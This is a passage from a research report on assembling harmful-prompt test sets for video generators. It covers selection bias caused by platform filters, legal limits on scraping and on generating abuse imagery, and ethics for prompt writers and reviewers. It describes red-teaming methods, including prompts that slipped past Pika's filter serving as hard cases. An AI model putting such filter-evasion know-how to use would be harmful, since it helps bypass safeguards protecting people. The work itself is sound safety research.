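The rule guarantees that no two surviving prompts score above 0.8, but it can delete more than it needs to. Suppose prompt A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C are different enough to keep both. The algorithm deletes A because of B, and B because of C, so only C survives. A long chain of small revisions can shrink to its last prompt in this way.

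Small changes in wording may be important in a harm test. A long description of a street scene and the same description with a body on the pavement could easily score above 0.8, and the algorithm would keep only the later one. It is safer to pick out the potentially harmful prompts first and then remove near-duplicates among them. De-duplication also changes the unsafe rate from a measure that gives popular requests more weight to one that counts each distinct idea roughly once.

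### What Pika's filter left behind

Pika banned harmful content on its server, where channels automatically rejected harmful prompts and moderators removed messages that broke the rules. When Wang and Yang built VidProM, they dropped every prompt without a video, noting that Pika might have banned some of these and users might have hidden others. The harmful prompts that remain are therefore mostly ones that got past Pika's filter.

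A made-up example shows how strongly this can change the mixture. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts, 800 openly worded and 200 indirect. The platform's filter blocks 95% of the open ones and 30% of the indirect ones. A researcher then searches for harmful prompts with a text classifier that recognises 90% of the open ones but only 10% of the indirect ones.

| | Openly worded | Indirectly worded | Indirect share |
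|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by users | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Left after the platform's filter | 40 | 140 | 78% |
| Found by the text classifier | 36 | 14 | 28% |

The platform's filter removes most of the openly worded requests, so most of what gets through is indirect. The classifier then misses most of these indirect requests. As a result, the final 50 prompts are mainly openly worded requests that the filter missed, and 28% are indirect, close to the 20% among the requests users sent.

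Something similar must affect prompt sets selected from VidProM by score. An early version of *T2VSafetyBench* took prompts with a Detoxify probability above 0.8 and kept 2,325 of them after review. Pika's filter had therefore let through thousands of prompts that a simple text classifier rates as almost certainly offensive.

This selection can help a tester, because prompts that passed one company's filter are realistic hard cases for another's, and the tester doesn't have to write them. They are also useful for testing an output filter, which mainly checks videos made from such prompts. A developer looking for weaknesses loses little by missing requests that any filter would block.

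Every prompt in VidProM had produced a Pika video at least once, so the dataset is a misleading guide to how often people ask for harmful videos. Blocked requests are missing, and a low count in one category can mean that users seldom asked for it or that Pika was good at blocking it. This selection also distorts comparisons between services. A test with these prompts includes harmful requests that Pika failed to block but none that it always blocked, while another service may block some of them simply because its filter is different. This is a practical concern because Miao and colleagues include Pika among the models they tested.

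The VidProM datasheet describes the collection as all possible instances up to February 2024, not a sample of a larger set, even though Wang and Yang had dropped the prompts without videos. They also published the original chat exports, which are listed on the *VidProM* dataset page. A researcher could search these for requests that never received a video. Messages deleted before the download would still be missing, and a missing video would not by itself prove that Pika had blocked the prompt.

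### The same effect in DiffusionDB and Lexica

DiffusionDB comes from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, where users could try the model before its public release in August 2022. It has 14 million images and about 1.8 million different prompts. The server banned sexual, violent and hateful images, but its filter blurred finished images instead of refusing prompts.

Wang and colleagues detected the blurred images and gave them a special score, so a tester can compare prompts whose pictures the filter caught with harmful ones it missed. VidProM has no such marker. Even with the score, the evidence is incomplete, because moderators could delete messages and the blurring doesn't flag harms the filter wasn't designed to detect.

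Many harmful prompts remained. More than 65,000 images came from prompts that included Donald Trump's name, and some of the prompts about politicians were demeaning. Others put female celebrities in sexual scenes or described false events in the war in Ukraine. Wang and colleagues found the prompts about false events by keyword search, and a toxicity score would probably have missed them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the early users were probably enthusiasts with experience of other generators, and their prompts may differ in style from a beginner's. This also applies to Lexica, because its first prompts came from the same server. I2P, the 404 prompts of Qu and colleagues and DiffusionDB therefore draw on one community and one set of rules. A study that pools them, as *Image-Perfect Imperfections* did, has a larger sample of that community but hardly a wider range of sources. The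 Lexica prompts had also been through the server's moderation. Even if the gallery had kept a blurred picture, a similarity search would be unlikely to find it.

### Mixed sources and prompts with pictures

For *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues assembled 14,711 prompts so that people could compare the resulting videos for helpfulness and harmlessness. They collected 5,203 from four generation channels on Discord and took 1,349 harmful ones from VidProM. They made the other 8,159 themselves, by rewriting image prompts or composing new ones on chosen themes, to balance the dataset better across 12 harm categories. They used GPT-4 to make a first classification and help discard meaningless text. About half of the prompts (48.6%) might lead to a harmful video.

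Users therefore wrote only 44.5% of the set. Its balance across harms reflects what the researchers wanted to cover, and Pika's selection also affects the VidProM share. Dai and colleagues publish the source of each prompt, so a tester can, and should, report the parts separately. Anyone who adds VidProM prompts to SafeSora should also check for duplicates.

Real requests also have a weakness. Many in SafeSora were so short that they named only a theme, such as a war video. Dai and colleagues had a language model expand some requests before generation, and 42.3% of the videos came from these expanded prompts. The harm in these videos may come from details the user never mentioned, or the expansion may have removed harm that the user did ask for. Commercial services also expand prompts, so this is realistic for them, but the videos then show how the whole system responds, not what the user's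 own words would have produced.

VidProM leaves out requests that began with a picture. Wang and Yang's *TIP-I2V* collects more than 1.70 million pairs of text and image prompts from users, and videos from five image-to-video models. Wang and Yang suggest using it to study misinformation. It is of limited use for text-to-video models because much of the request is in the picture, as it is on 4chan's request board.

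The table compares the sources that supply text a tester can send to a text-to-video model.

| Source | Purpose of the text | Moderation before collection | Attached output | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan set of Qu and colleagues | Talking to other forum users | No generator's filter | None | June 2016 to July 2017 |
| Lexica searches, including I2P | Requests to Stable Diffusion | Server rules and an image filter on Discord | The image that matched the search | 2022 for the first search and I2P |
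| DiffusionDB | Requests to Stable Diffusion | The same rules and filter, with blurred images marked | About eight images per prompt | August 2022 |
| VidProM | Requests to Pika's video model | Automatic rejection, moderators, then removal of prompts without a video | One Pika video and three from open models | July 2023 to February 2024 |
| SafeSora, users' part | Requests to video models on Discord | Pika's filter for the VidProM share | Videos, some from expanded prompts | About 2023 to 2024 |
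| SafeSora, researchers' part | Balancing the dataset | None | Videos, some from expanded prompts | About 2024 |

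## What the law allows when collecting prompts and generating videos

Building and using a prompt set involves three acts that the law treats separately: copying text from a site, storing and sharing it, and running it through a model to make videos. Permission for one act does not cover the others. Copying and sharing mostly raise civil questions of contract, copyright and privacy, and the likely consequences are a closed account, a lawsuit or a fine. Making a video, however, can be a serious crime even if nobody else sees it.

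### Scraping and terms of service

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Act. But later that year a trial court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

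Whether a site's terms bind a scraper depends partly on whether the scraper has an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data company from collecting public pages while logged out. Another judge in the same California court dismissed a similar suit by X that year, partly because federal copyright law overrides a contract that would give a platform control over text its users own. These are trial-court decisions, so other courts need not follow them.

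Anyone can read 4chan without an account, and the site offers a public API for reading its threads. Discord requires an account, and its terms forbid scraping without written consent. Someone who exports a Discord channel has accepted those terms, so they can't argue, as a logged-out visitor to a site might, that they never agreed to them.

Some newer lawsuits rely less on contract. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, but also for unjust enrichment and interference with its servers. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies under a copyright rule against bypassing technical protections, and Google used the same rule against the scraping company SerpApi that December. These claims pose little risk to a research team that keeps to a site's rate limits and stops when blocked, but much more to one that disguises its traffic to get past a block,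 even if every page it copies is public.

Platforms mostly sue commercial scrapers, but research groups can also face lawsuits. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, over research that used scraped posts, and lost in the trial court in 2024.

European law gives site owners somewhat more power. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that site owners can use contracts to restrict how others use their data, even where no copyright or database right protects it. In the UK, getting past a login or a block without authorisation can be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

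### Copyright in a prompt

Many prompts are too short or too ordinary for copyright. US law doesn't protect single words and short phrases. EU law protects words that express the author's own intellectual creation, and in *Infopaq* (2009) the Court of Justice accepted that an 11-word extract could meet that test. The prompts that Qu and colleagues took from 4chan and Lexica are short on average, so few of them would support a strong copyright claim. A paragraph-long scene from VidProM might well support one. EU and UK law also give a separate database right to whoever invested substantially in assembling a collection, and the owner of a prompt gallery could qualify.

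Researchers in Europe can often copy text even when it is protected by copyright. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them, and a site's terms cannot override this right. Article 4 gives everyone else, including companies, a weaker right that does not apply if the rights holder has opted out. Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows such copying only for non-commercial research, and contracts cannot override that permission either.

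US copyright law has no specific exception and relies on fair use, which weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on its market. There is a good case that a non-commercial test set is fair use, because hardly anyone sells individual harmful prompts.

These European exceptions cover copying for analysis but generally not publication. Under section 29A, passing a copy to someone else without the owner's permission infringes copyright. Article 3 lets a research organisation keep its copies securely, including to verify results, but has no provision for posting them online. A European team may therefore be allowed to collect a set of prompts but still need a licence to release it.

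The best-known case on research datasets only partly applies to prompt sets. A photographer sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for copying a photograph while building a large collection of image links and captions. Courts in Hamburg sided with LAION in 2024 and on appeal in December 2025. But LAION published links to the pictures, whereas a prompt set usually contains the protected text itself.

### The permissions attached to VidProM

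To publish the VidProM prompts, Wang and Yang relied on section 4.5.a of Pika's terms of service, which made users' inputs and outputs available under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0. It lets anyone copy, share and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. On the dataset's page, they apply the same licence to the prompts, Pika's videos and the raw exports of its Discord channels. The videos from the three open models come under three different licences, so a tester who downloads everything has to track which licence applies to each file.

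| Source of permission | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pika's CC BY-NC 4.0 term | Copyright in prompts and Pika videos, for non-commercial use | Privacy, named people, other chat in the raw exports |
| Discord's terms | Whether an account holder may export a channel | What later users of the dataset may do |
| EU and UK research exceptions | Copying for analysis, even against a site's terms | Publishing the text |
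| Terms of the video service under test | Which prompts a customer may send | Whether the resulting video is legal |

The Creative Commons licence is valid only if Pika had the right to grant it. A user who pasted in a passage from someone else's story could not give Pika that right. The legal position of the raw exports is even less certain, because Pika's term covers inputs and outputs, and a conversation between two users in the same channel seems to be neither.

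Pika also could not waive Discord's rules, because they are a separate agreement between Discord and each account holder. A researcher who downloads the dataset from Hugging Face has not scraped Discord, so if anyone breached the contract, it was whoever exported the data.

VidProM's licence allows only non-commercial use, which it defines by the purpose of the use and not by the type of organisation. A university can safely use the dataset in a published benchmark, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a video company can use it to check a product before selling it. The check could count as non-commercial because safety testing benefits the public, or as commercial because it is a step in bringing the product to market. A company that wants certainty should ask for permission or write its own prompts.

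The tested service's own terms usually ban requests for harmful content. An outside tester who sends hundreds of adversarial prompts may lose their account during the study unless the company has agreed to the test.

### Usernames and people named in prompts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version apply to information about identifiable living people, even if it is already public. A username usually counts, and so does a prompt that names a politician. The US has no general federal equivalent, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses and exempt much public information.

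Both European regimes let researchers reuse data collected for another purpose and skip notifying each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort, provided they have safeguards such as collecting no more than they need. The rules are stricter for data about political opinions, religion and sex life. An exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves doesn't cover a sexual prompt about a singer, because the singer didn't write it. A username attached to a request for illegal images may also count as data about a criminal offence, which the GDPR restricts further.

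Deleting usernames may not make the remaining text anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that whether data is anonymous can depend on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person. Prompts are easy to trace if the original channel is still searchable. VidProM makes tracing easier because its cleaned file gives each prompt's wording and time, and the same public folder contains the raw exports, which normally show who posted each message. A team that builds a test set from VidProM should leave out the timestamps and avoid downloading the exports unless it needs them.

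The Creative Commons licence requires credit but accepts any reasonable form of it. Naming Pika and the dataset is probably enough where the users themselves have not asked for credit.

### Sexual content involving children in US law

Making a gory or hateful video in private is usually legal, but publishing it may not be. Sexual content involving children is the hardest case because producing it is generally a crime even if it is never published. It is also a growing problem in video. The UK government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The increase reported in the factsheet implies that the charity identified 13 the year before.

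In the US, the federal child pornography statutes cover images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that look just like those of a real child. A separate federal provision, section 1466A, covers obscene images of minors, including entirely fictional ones. Both apply to producing, distributing, and possessing images.

*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026, LAW.co) tests the limits of section 1466A. The government alleges that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor. On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free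 Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on virtual child pornography. The judges had concerns about applying these precedents to modern image generators but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves."

The ruling gives testers almost no protection. The charges for producing, distributing and transferring the images remain, and running a prompt through a model is production. The decision covers obscene images kept at home, so it does not clearly extend to a laboratory or a company's servers. The government also conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, and a tester often can't establish the same about a stranger's prompt.

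Neither set of rules has an exception for safety testing. The closest is a defence to possession for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police without showing anyone else. That might help a tester who gets one such video by accident, but it does not cover production, and a batch test could exceed the limit in minutes.

Lawyers disagree about the legality of realistic images that are not obscene. After *Free Speech Coalition*, Congress rewrote the ban to cover computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones, but allowed the defence that no actual child was used. It is hard to say whether training a model on pictures of real children counts as use. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that many such images come from open-source models trained partly on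 real abuse pictures. A tester can rarely rule out that a commercial video model was trained on them too.

The same article describes a Stanford proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that companies can test their models for this material without prosecution. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, who argues that current law does not adequately protect well-intentioned testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users. Pixel Envy agrees but doubts that legal risk explains the failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it is not convinced that the company much wants a safer model.

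According to Newser, Pfefferkorn cites as a precedent the Justice Department's 2022 policy against bringing federal hacking charges over good-faith cybersecurity research. A similar policy for AI testing would be quicker to adopt than a statute but weaker, because a later administration could withdraw it and state prosecutors could ignore it.

### The UK's authorised-testing scheme

*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that UK law has no equivalent of the *Stanley* protection. Making, possessing or distributing an AI-generated abuse image is already illegal in the UK. The Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a realistic generated picture as a "pseudo-photograph" and applies much the same offences to it as to a photograph.

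The mental element of the offence is a particular problem for adversarial testing. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that "making" an image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent picture of a child. Testers choose adversarial prompts for their likely results, and a log of their reasons for choosing each one could be evidence for the prosecution.

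The 1978 Act has an exception for making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The government evidently doesn't think companies can rely on this, although a tester could argue that finding weaknesses in a model prevents crime. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked" from testing for such material or face significant legal risk if they do, and that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

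Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The testing must aim to find out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to create it. The second purpose covers testing an ordinary commercial video model.

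An earlier draft of the power covered only tools built to make child abuse images, but the final version also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, among other offences. When the government announced the change in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child-safety charities could become authorised testers. The Act does not list who is eligible, so a university team might also qualify.

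The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, allow it to be suspended or withdrawn, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office expects the conditions to be technical and to change as the models change.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but only to let the government make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any. Until it does, nobody can obtain an authorisation under the scheme, and the ordinary criminal law applies to every tester.

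Even if the scheme were working, an authorisation would cover only the listed offences, which concern sexual and obscene material. It would not be a defence to a terrorism charge or to a copyright or data protection claim. It also would not protect a British tester from prosecution in another country if the model ran on servers there.

Two other parts of the Act may affect people who collect material from forums, although neither had taken effect by August 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence to possess a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says this will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. But the definition includes electronic files, so it could cover some of the small add-on files that users trade on 4chan, and a researcher who downloads a whole thread could end up possessing one.

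Section 75 extends an existing offence of possessing advice about abusing children to advice about creating abuse images. A bare prompt is a request and probably not advice, but a collection of prompts with notes on which ones worked looks much more like a guide. Having a legitimate reason to possess one is a defence, but a public release would give the material to people who have no such reason.

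### The position in the EU

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise realistic images of children in sexual situations, including generated ones. States may exempt a person who makes such images only for private use, if no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. A test that sends outputs to colleagues or paid raters would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

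The directive applies to conduct "without right", and its preamble says that this wording lets states provide a defence for scientific purposes. Testing can therefore be lawful, but only where national law provides that defence. A project with partners in three countries needs legal advice in each, and should follow the strictest advice when choosing where to make and store the videos.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) includes researchers who also publish models among the people who need to understand their own criminal risk when users generate abuse material. A team that fine-tunes an open video model to study its failures should consider this risk before posting the weights.

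### Sexual images of real adults

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one, subject to conditions on privacy and harm. It does not punish making the image. It exempts good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific purpose, but relying on this exemption to send clips to hundreds of online raters would be unwise. State law can be stricter. Texas, for example, punishes producing a sexually explicit deepfake video without the consent of the person depicted.

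In England and Wales, intentionally creating a sexual image that appears to show a real adult who has not consented is itself an offence. Parliament added this offence in 2025, and the government brought it into force in early 2026. Asking someone else to create such an image is also an offence. A safety tester could try the defence of reasonable excuse, but it's a poor basis for planning a study. Both offences are on the list for the authorised-testing scheme. The lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland contain no matching creation offence, so what the law allows can differ within the UK. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) adds an offence aimed at those who make or supply tools for generating such images.

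EU states have until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive that requires this sets only a minimum, and some states may punish creation alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has collected 1,000 candidate prompts from a generation channel, with links to the videos that users received. Before running anything, two people sort the text without opening the videos.

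| Prompts | Number | What to do before generation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, subject under 18 | 12 | Remove and never run |
| Sexual, age unclear | 18 | Remove and never run |
| Sexual, named adult described as a child | 5 | Remove and never run |
| Sexual, named adult | 30 | Leave unrun without that person's consent |
| Not sexual, named adult | 40 | Can usually run; keep the videos private |
| All others | 895 | Run within the law and the terms agreed with the service |

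The 18 unclear prompts belong with the 12 obvious ones because the tester can't control how old a generated person will look. UK law treats a realistic generated figure as a child if the predominant impression is of a child, whatever age the prompt gave. Running an unclear prompt to find out how old the person looks could therefore itself be an offence.

The five prompts that describe adults as children pose a real legal risk. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026) reports that investigators found the defendant had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as minors being sexually abused. Those images were not lawful just because the celebrities were adults. The jury also heard evidence about images of real children.

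The linked videos need more care than the text. If a link next to one of the first 35 prompts may lead to an abuse video, nobody on the team should open it to check. Downloading an image can count as making a copy under UK law. The team should send the web address, but not the file, to the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US, or the national hotline in an EU country. US law requires online service providers to report apparent abuse material they find, but it does not normally require an academic who comes across a link to do so. Reporting is still the safest course and may help a real child. If a prompt identifies a real child or describes abuse that may be happening, the team should contact the police even if there is no video.

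Lawyers would probably disagree about whether to keep the text of the 35 prompts. Deleting it reduces the legal risk from obscenity and guidance offences, and CHILD USA considers the liability of dataset holders unsettled in the US and Canada. But deleting it after making a report could destroy evidence. A sensible arrangement is to remove the prompts from the working set at once, allow only one responsible person to access them, and ask the hotline, the police or a lawyer whether to keep them. The published study can still give the number removed.

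Sending the 35 prompts to a commercial service is risky even though the service will almost certainly block them, because a filter failure, which the test is meant to find, would produce an illegal video. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends imitating how offenders really behave while staying within legal limits, and these aims can conflict. A company can avoid part of the problem by testing its prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so that a missed prompt produces only a log entry. An outside tester would need the company's help to do that, as well as legal advice on storing and sending the text.

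Replacing the names in the 30 prompts about real adults with those of fictional adults would remove one legal problem. The team would then have to label the prompts as altered, since no user wrote them in that form, and the results would be weak evidence of whether the service protects real people.

The team therefore runs 935 prompts. If 280 of them yield harmful videos, the unsafe rate is 280/935, or about 30%. The rate for the original 1,000 could be anywhere from 28% to 34.5%, depending on how many of the 65 unrun prompts would have yielded harmful videos.

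## Protecting people and deciding what to release

Even prompts that a team may lawfully copy and run can harm the people who wrote them, the people named in them, the reviewers who watch the resulting videos, and anyone targeted by someone who misuses the published set. Ethics boards, which assess research on people, have mostly considered the risks to reviewers.

### Public text and the consent of its writers

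The case for using public posts without consent starts from the fact that anyone can read them, and people who post on 4chan know that strangers will. *4chan and /b/* (Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2011) found that more than 90% of the posts it studied were fully anonymous, so researchers usually have no identifiable person to ask for consent or to embarrass. US research rules largely accept this reasoning. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, people whom researchers never contact are subjects only if the researchers use identifiable private information about them, and a public post is not normally private.

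Text isn't free to reuse just because anyone can read it. Markham and Buchanan (2012), in *Ethical Decision-Making and Internet Research*, their guidelines for the Association of Internet Researchers, point out that people who speak in public may still expect limits on how others use their words. On 4chan, for example, people can reasonably expect their posts to disappear. Most threads that Bernstein and colleagues followed were gone within five minutes, although slower boards keep theirs longer. Adding a post to a prompt set preserves it permanently in a file of harmful text.

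Studies of users partly support the reply. Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research, how they did it, and what it was about. This is only indirect evidence about people who type prompts into a generation channel. They can see other users' requests, so they know they have an audience, but they probably expect it to be other people trying out the same tool.

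Asking for permission hardly works. Hudson and Bruckman (2004), in *"Go Away"*, told chatroom users that they were being studied and met considerable hostility. When they offered 766 people the chance to opt in, four did. Consent would be even harder to get for adversarial prompts, because the people who asked for the worst videos have the most reason to refuse. A set built only from consenting writers would therefore lack much of the material it was meant to capture.

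That is a reason to go ahead without consent, but only if the team also reduces the risk to the writers. In the association's 2020 guidelines, *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, franzke and colleagues suggest that a large project can wait until publication to seek consent, and then ask only the people it wants to quote. This suits a study that quotes five posts, but a prompt set consists entirely of quotations, so the team would still have to ask every writer. Publishing anonymous 4chan sentences from 2016 without consent still seems reasonable, since hardly anyone could connect them to a person. The case for publishing Discord users' words is weaker because they have lasting accounts, and a test set doesn't need their usernames.

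When they built DiffusionDB, Wang and colleagues inferred consent from the server's terms instead of notifying users. Under those terms, users gave up intellectual property claims and were told that anyone could use the images for any purpose. The terms settle who may copy a prompt, but they are weak evidence that someone playing with an image generator agreed to be studied.

They also replaced each Discord username with a hash, a fixed string of characters calculated from the name. A hash can't be reversed, but unless the researchers add a secret value before hashing, anyone can hash a guessed name and check for a match. Discord usernames in 2022 ended in four digits, so someone who knew the rest of a name had only 10,000 possibilities to try. Because the same hash appears beside every image a user made, one correct guess exposes all of that user's prompts. Assigning each user a random number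 would be safer and would still show how many people contributed.

### People named in the prompts

A singer or politician named in a prompt did not post it in the channel, so the argument from public posting does not apply to them. Researchers tend to overlook this. In the DiffusionDB datasheet, Wang and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether individuals could be identified from the data, and they call the risk of harm minimal because the data were already public. Yet they think some of the dataset's sexual prompts about female celebrities could count as non-consensual pornography, so their "No" makes sense only for the people who typed the prompts.

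Miao and colleagues include a harm category for public figures and print sample prompts that name real people. In the paper's checklist, they mark the questions about consent and personally identifiable information as not applicable. They masked or blurred the paper's pornographic, violent, gory and disturbing pictures to protect readers rather than the people shown, and they mention no such treatment for the picture of a public figure.

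The people depicted are often private individuals, and mostly women. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), examined image-editing tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest partly on a language model's judgements. The researchers tested the tools with an AI-generated picture of a person instead of a photograph of a real one.

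A similar substitution works for many text prompts. A text-to-video model can depict a named person only if it has learned what that person looks like, and it has almost certainly not learned the face of someone's former classmate. Replacing a private person's name with an invented one therefore changes the test very little. If a famous name is the point of the test, the team can keep it but should not print any frames from the video.

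### What the ethics boards decided

Ethics boards commonly sort projects into those that are not human-subjects research, those that are exempt and those that need approval. Exempt research still involves human subjects, but it belongs to a low-risk class that the board does not have to review in full.

*Unsafe Diffusion*, by Qu and colleagues, fell outside human-subjects research because it used public text and only the researchers labelled images. That put it outside a review board's remit, but the 4chan posters, or the people they wrote about, might still have objected.

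Miao and colleagues discussed their procedures and human evaluation with a review board and received an exempt decision covering the 60 volunteers who watched the videos. The team worked in Beijing, so its board did not have to use the US exemption categories. A US board might have hesitated, because the Common Rule's exemption for harmless experiments excludes material that participants are likely to find offensive, although another exemption covers surveys.

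Pang and colleagues obtained ethics approval for their rating survey before they built the questionnaire. Their conference slides list the ethics protocol under video labelling, separately from the collection of prompts and videos. The approval therefore protected the online raters, but it seems not to have covered the researchers' own sorting of thousands of generated videos or the reuse of the prompts.

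DiffusionDB had no ethics review. None of these four outcomes shows that a board considered the interests of the people who wrote the prompts or were named in them. A team that wants those interests considered will probably have to raise them itself, for example by describing the prompts in its application even when the form covers only participants.

### Protecting the people who watch

The three projects that labelled outputs exposed very different numbers of people to very different amounts of material.

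| | Qu and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The researchers themselves | 403 paid online raters | 60 volunteers, mostly students |
| Items per reviewer | Up to 800 images | 30 videos | About 310 videos |
| Harmful items among them | Up to 220 | About 13 | About 125 |
| Main protection | No outsiders exposed | Warnings and the right to withdraw | Health screening, warnings, breaks and the right to withdraw |

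Raters found 44% of Pang and colleagues' videos unsafe, or about 13 in a batch of 30. Miao and colleagues ran 689 prompts on nine models, for up to 6,201 videos, and had at least three volunteers judge each one. The volunteers judged about 40% of the videos harmful. Their work came to an estimated 18,600 viewings, or 310 per volunteer. The total would be lower if some requests were blocked and higher if there was a second round of checking.

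Research on people who watch such material for a living suggests that frequent exposure is the main danger. *Witnessing Images of Extreme Violence* (Feinstein, Audet and Waknine, 2014) surveyed 116 journalists who handled graphic footage sent in by the public. Those who saw it frequently had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, and frequency mattered more than the length of exposure. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among content moderators, more than a quarter of whom had moderate to severe psychological distress. Both studies are surveys, so they can't prove that the footage caused the symptoms, and both cover people who do this work for months or years.

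A single session with 13 harmful clips is a much smaller exposure than those journalists and moderators face. The researchers come closest to it because they generate the videos, sort them, settle disagreements and then repeat this for the next model. Having only the researchers label the videos spares outsiders, but it concentrates the exposure on a few people who have no formal right to withdraw. A doctoral student may find it harder to refuse than a participant recruited through a survey site would.

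Pang and colleagues put their warning on the first page of the survey and in its listing on Prolific, the recruitment site. Raters had to be over 18, earned $10.15 an hour and could leave at any time without penalty. The warnings probably did little to make the videos less distressing. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not reduce their distress afterwards. Warnings are still useful in a rating study because people then know what they are agreeing to, but the right to leave protects them more.

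Payment rules can weaken participants' right to withdraw. Pang and colleagues recruited 600 people for their main survey, and the 197 who failed an attention check received only 10% of the pay. They also report excluding people based on completion rates. If any of the 197 had stopped watching because the videos upset them, losing the pay in effect penalized them for stopping. A safer rule is to pay in full anyone who leaves after seeing the first harmful video, and to use attention checks that don't require looking closely at gore.

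Miao and colleagues screened their volunteers more carefully. They accepted only adults in good physical and mental health, and excluded people with heart disease or a tendency to faint at the sight of blood. Volunteers saw definitions and examples before they agreed to continue, watched in a bright, spacious room, and had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. At 20 seconds per video, watching and rating 310 videos would take about an hour and three quarters, plus five breaks. Staff in a supervised room can notice someone in distress, but leaving is more awkward than closing a browser tab, especially for students if the researchers teach at their university.

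Changing how the footage looks can also help reviewers. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tried greyscale and blurring in a working review operation. Greyscale significantly changed the emotional effect of the work, but reviewers found full blurring difficult to work with. For a video test, reviewers could start in greyscale and switch to colour only when the label depends on it, as it may for blood. Muting the sound by default is another easy precaution.

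### What a published set adds for someone who can read the source

A list of openly worded prompts gives little help to people looking for abusive text or violent video, because they can find the text on 4chan and can usually describe the video themselves. The list does save them the work of selecting prompts, but the 4chan selection favoured sentences that an old image model could draw, which is little use to someone who already knows what they want to see.

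A release is more dangerous when it contains information that the source site lacks. A record of which wording got past which company's filter is close to a set of instructions for bypassing that filter, at least until the company repairs it. People can misuse a finished video without access to a model. Gathering scattered public remarks in one place can also do harm. For example, a downloadable file of forty degrading prompts about one woman is worse for her than the same prompts scattered through eight months of chat.

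Withholding the prompts also has drawbacks. Other researchers can't check whether a high unsafe rate came from a few odd sentences, or run the same test on later models. Developers can't reproduce the failures, which they need to do to fix them. Open release has a scientific drawback too, because public prompts can leak into training data, but it at least lets other researchers see what was tested.

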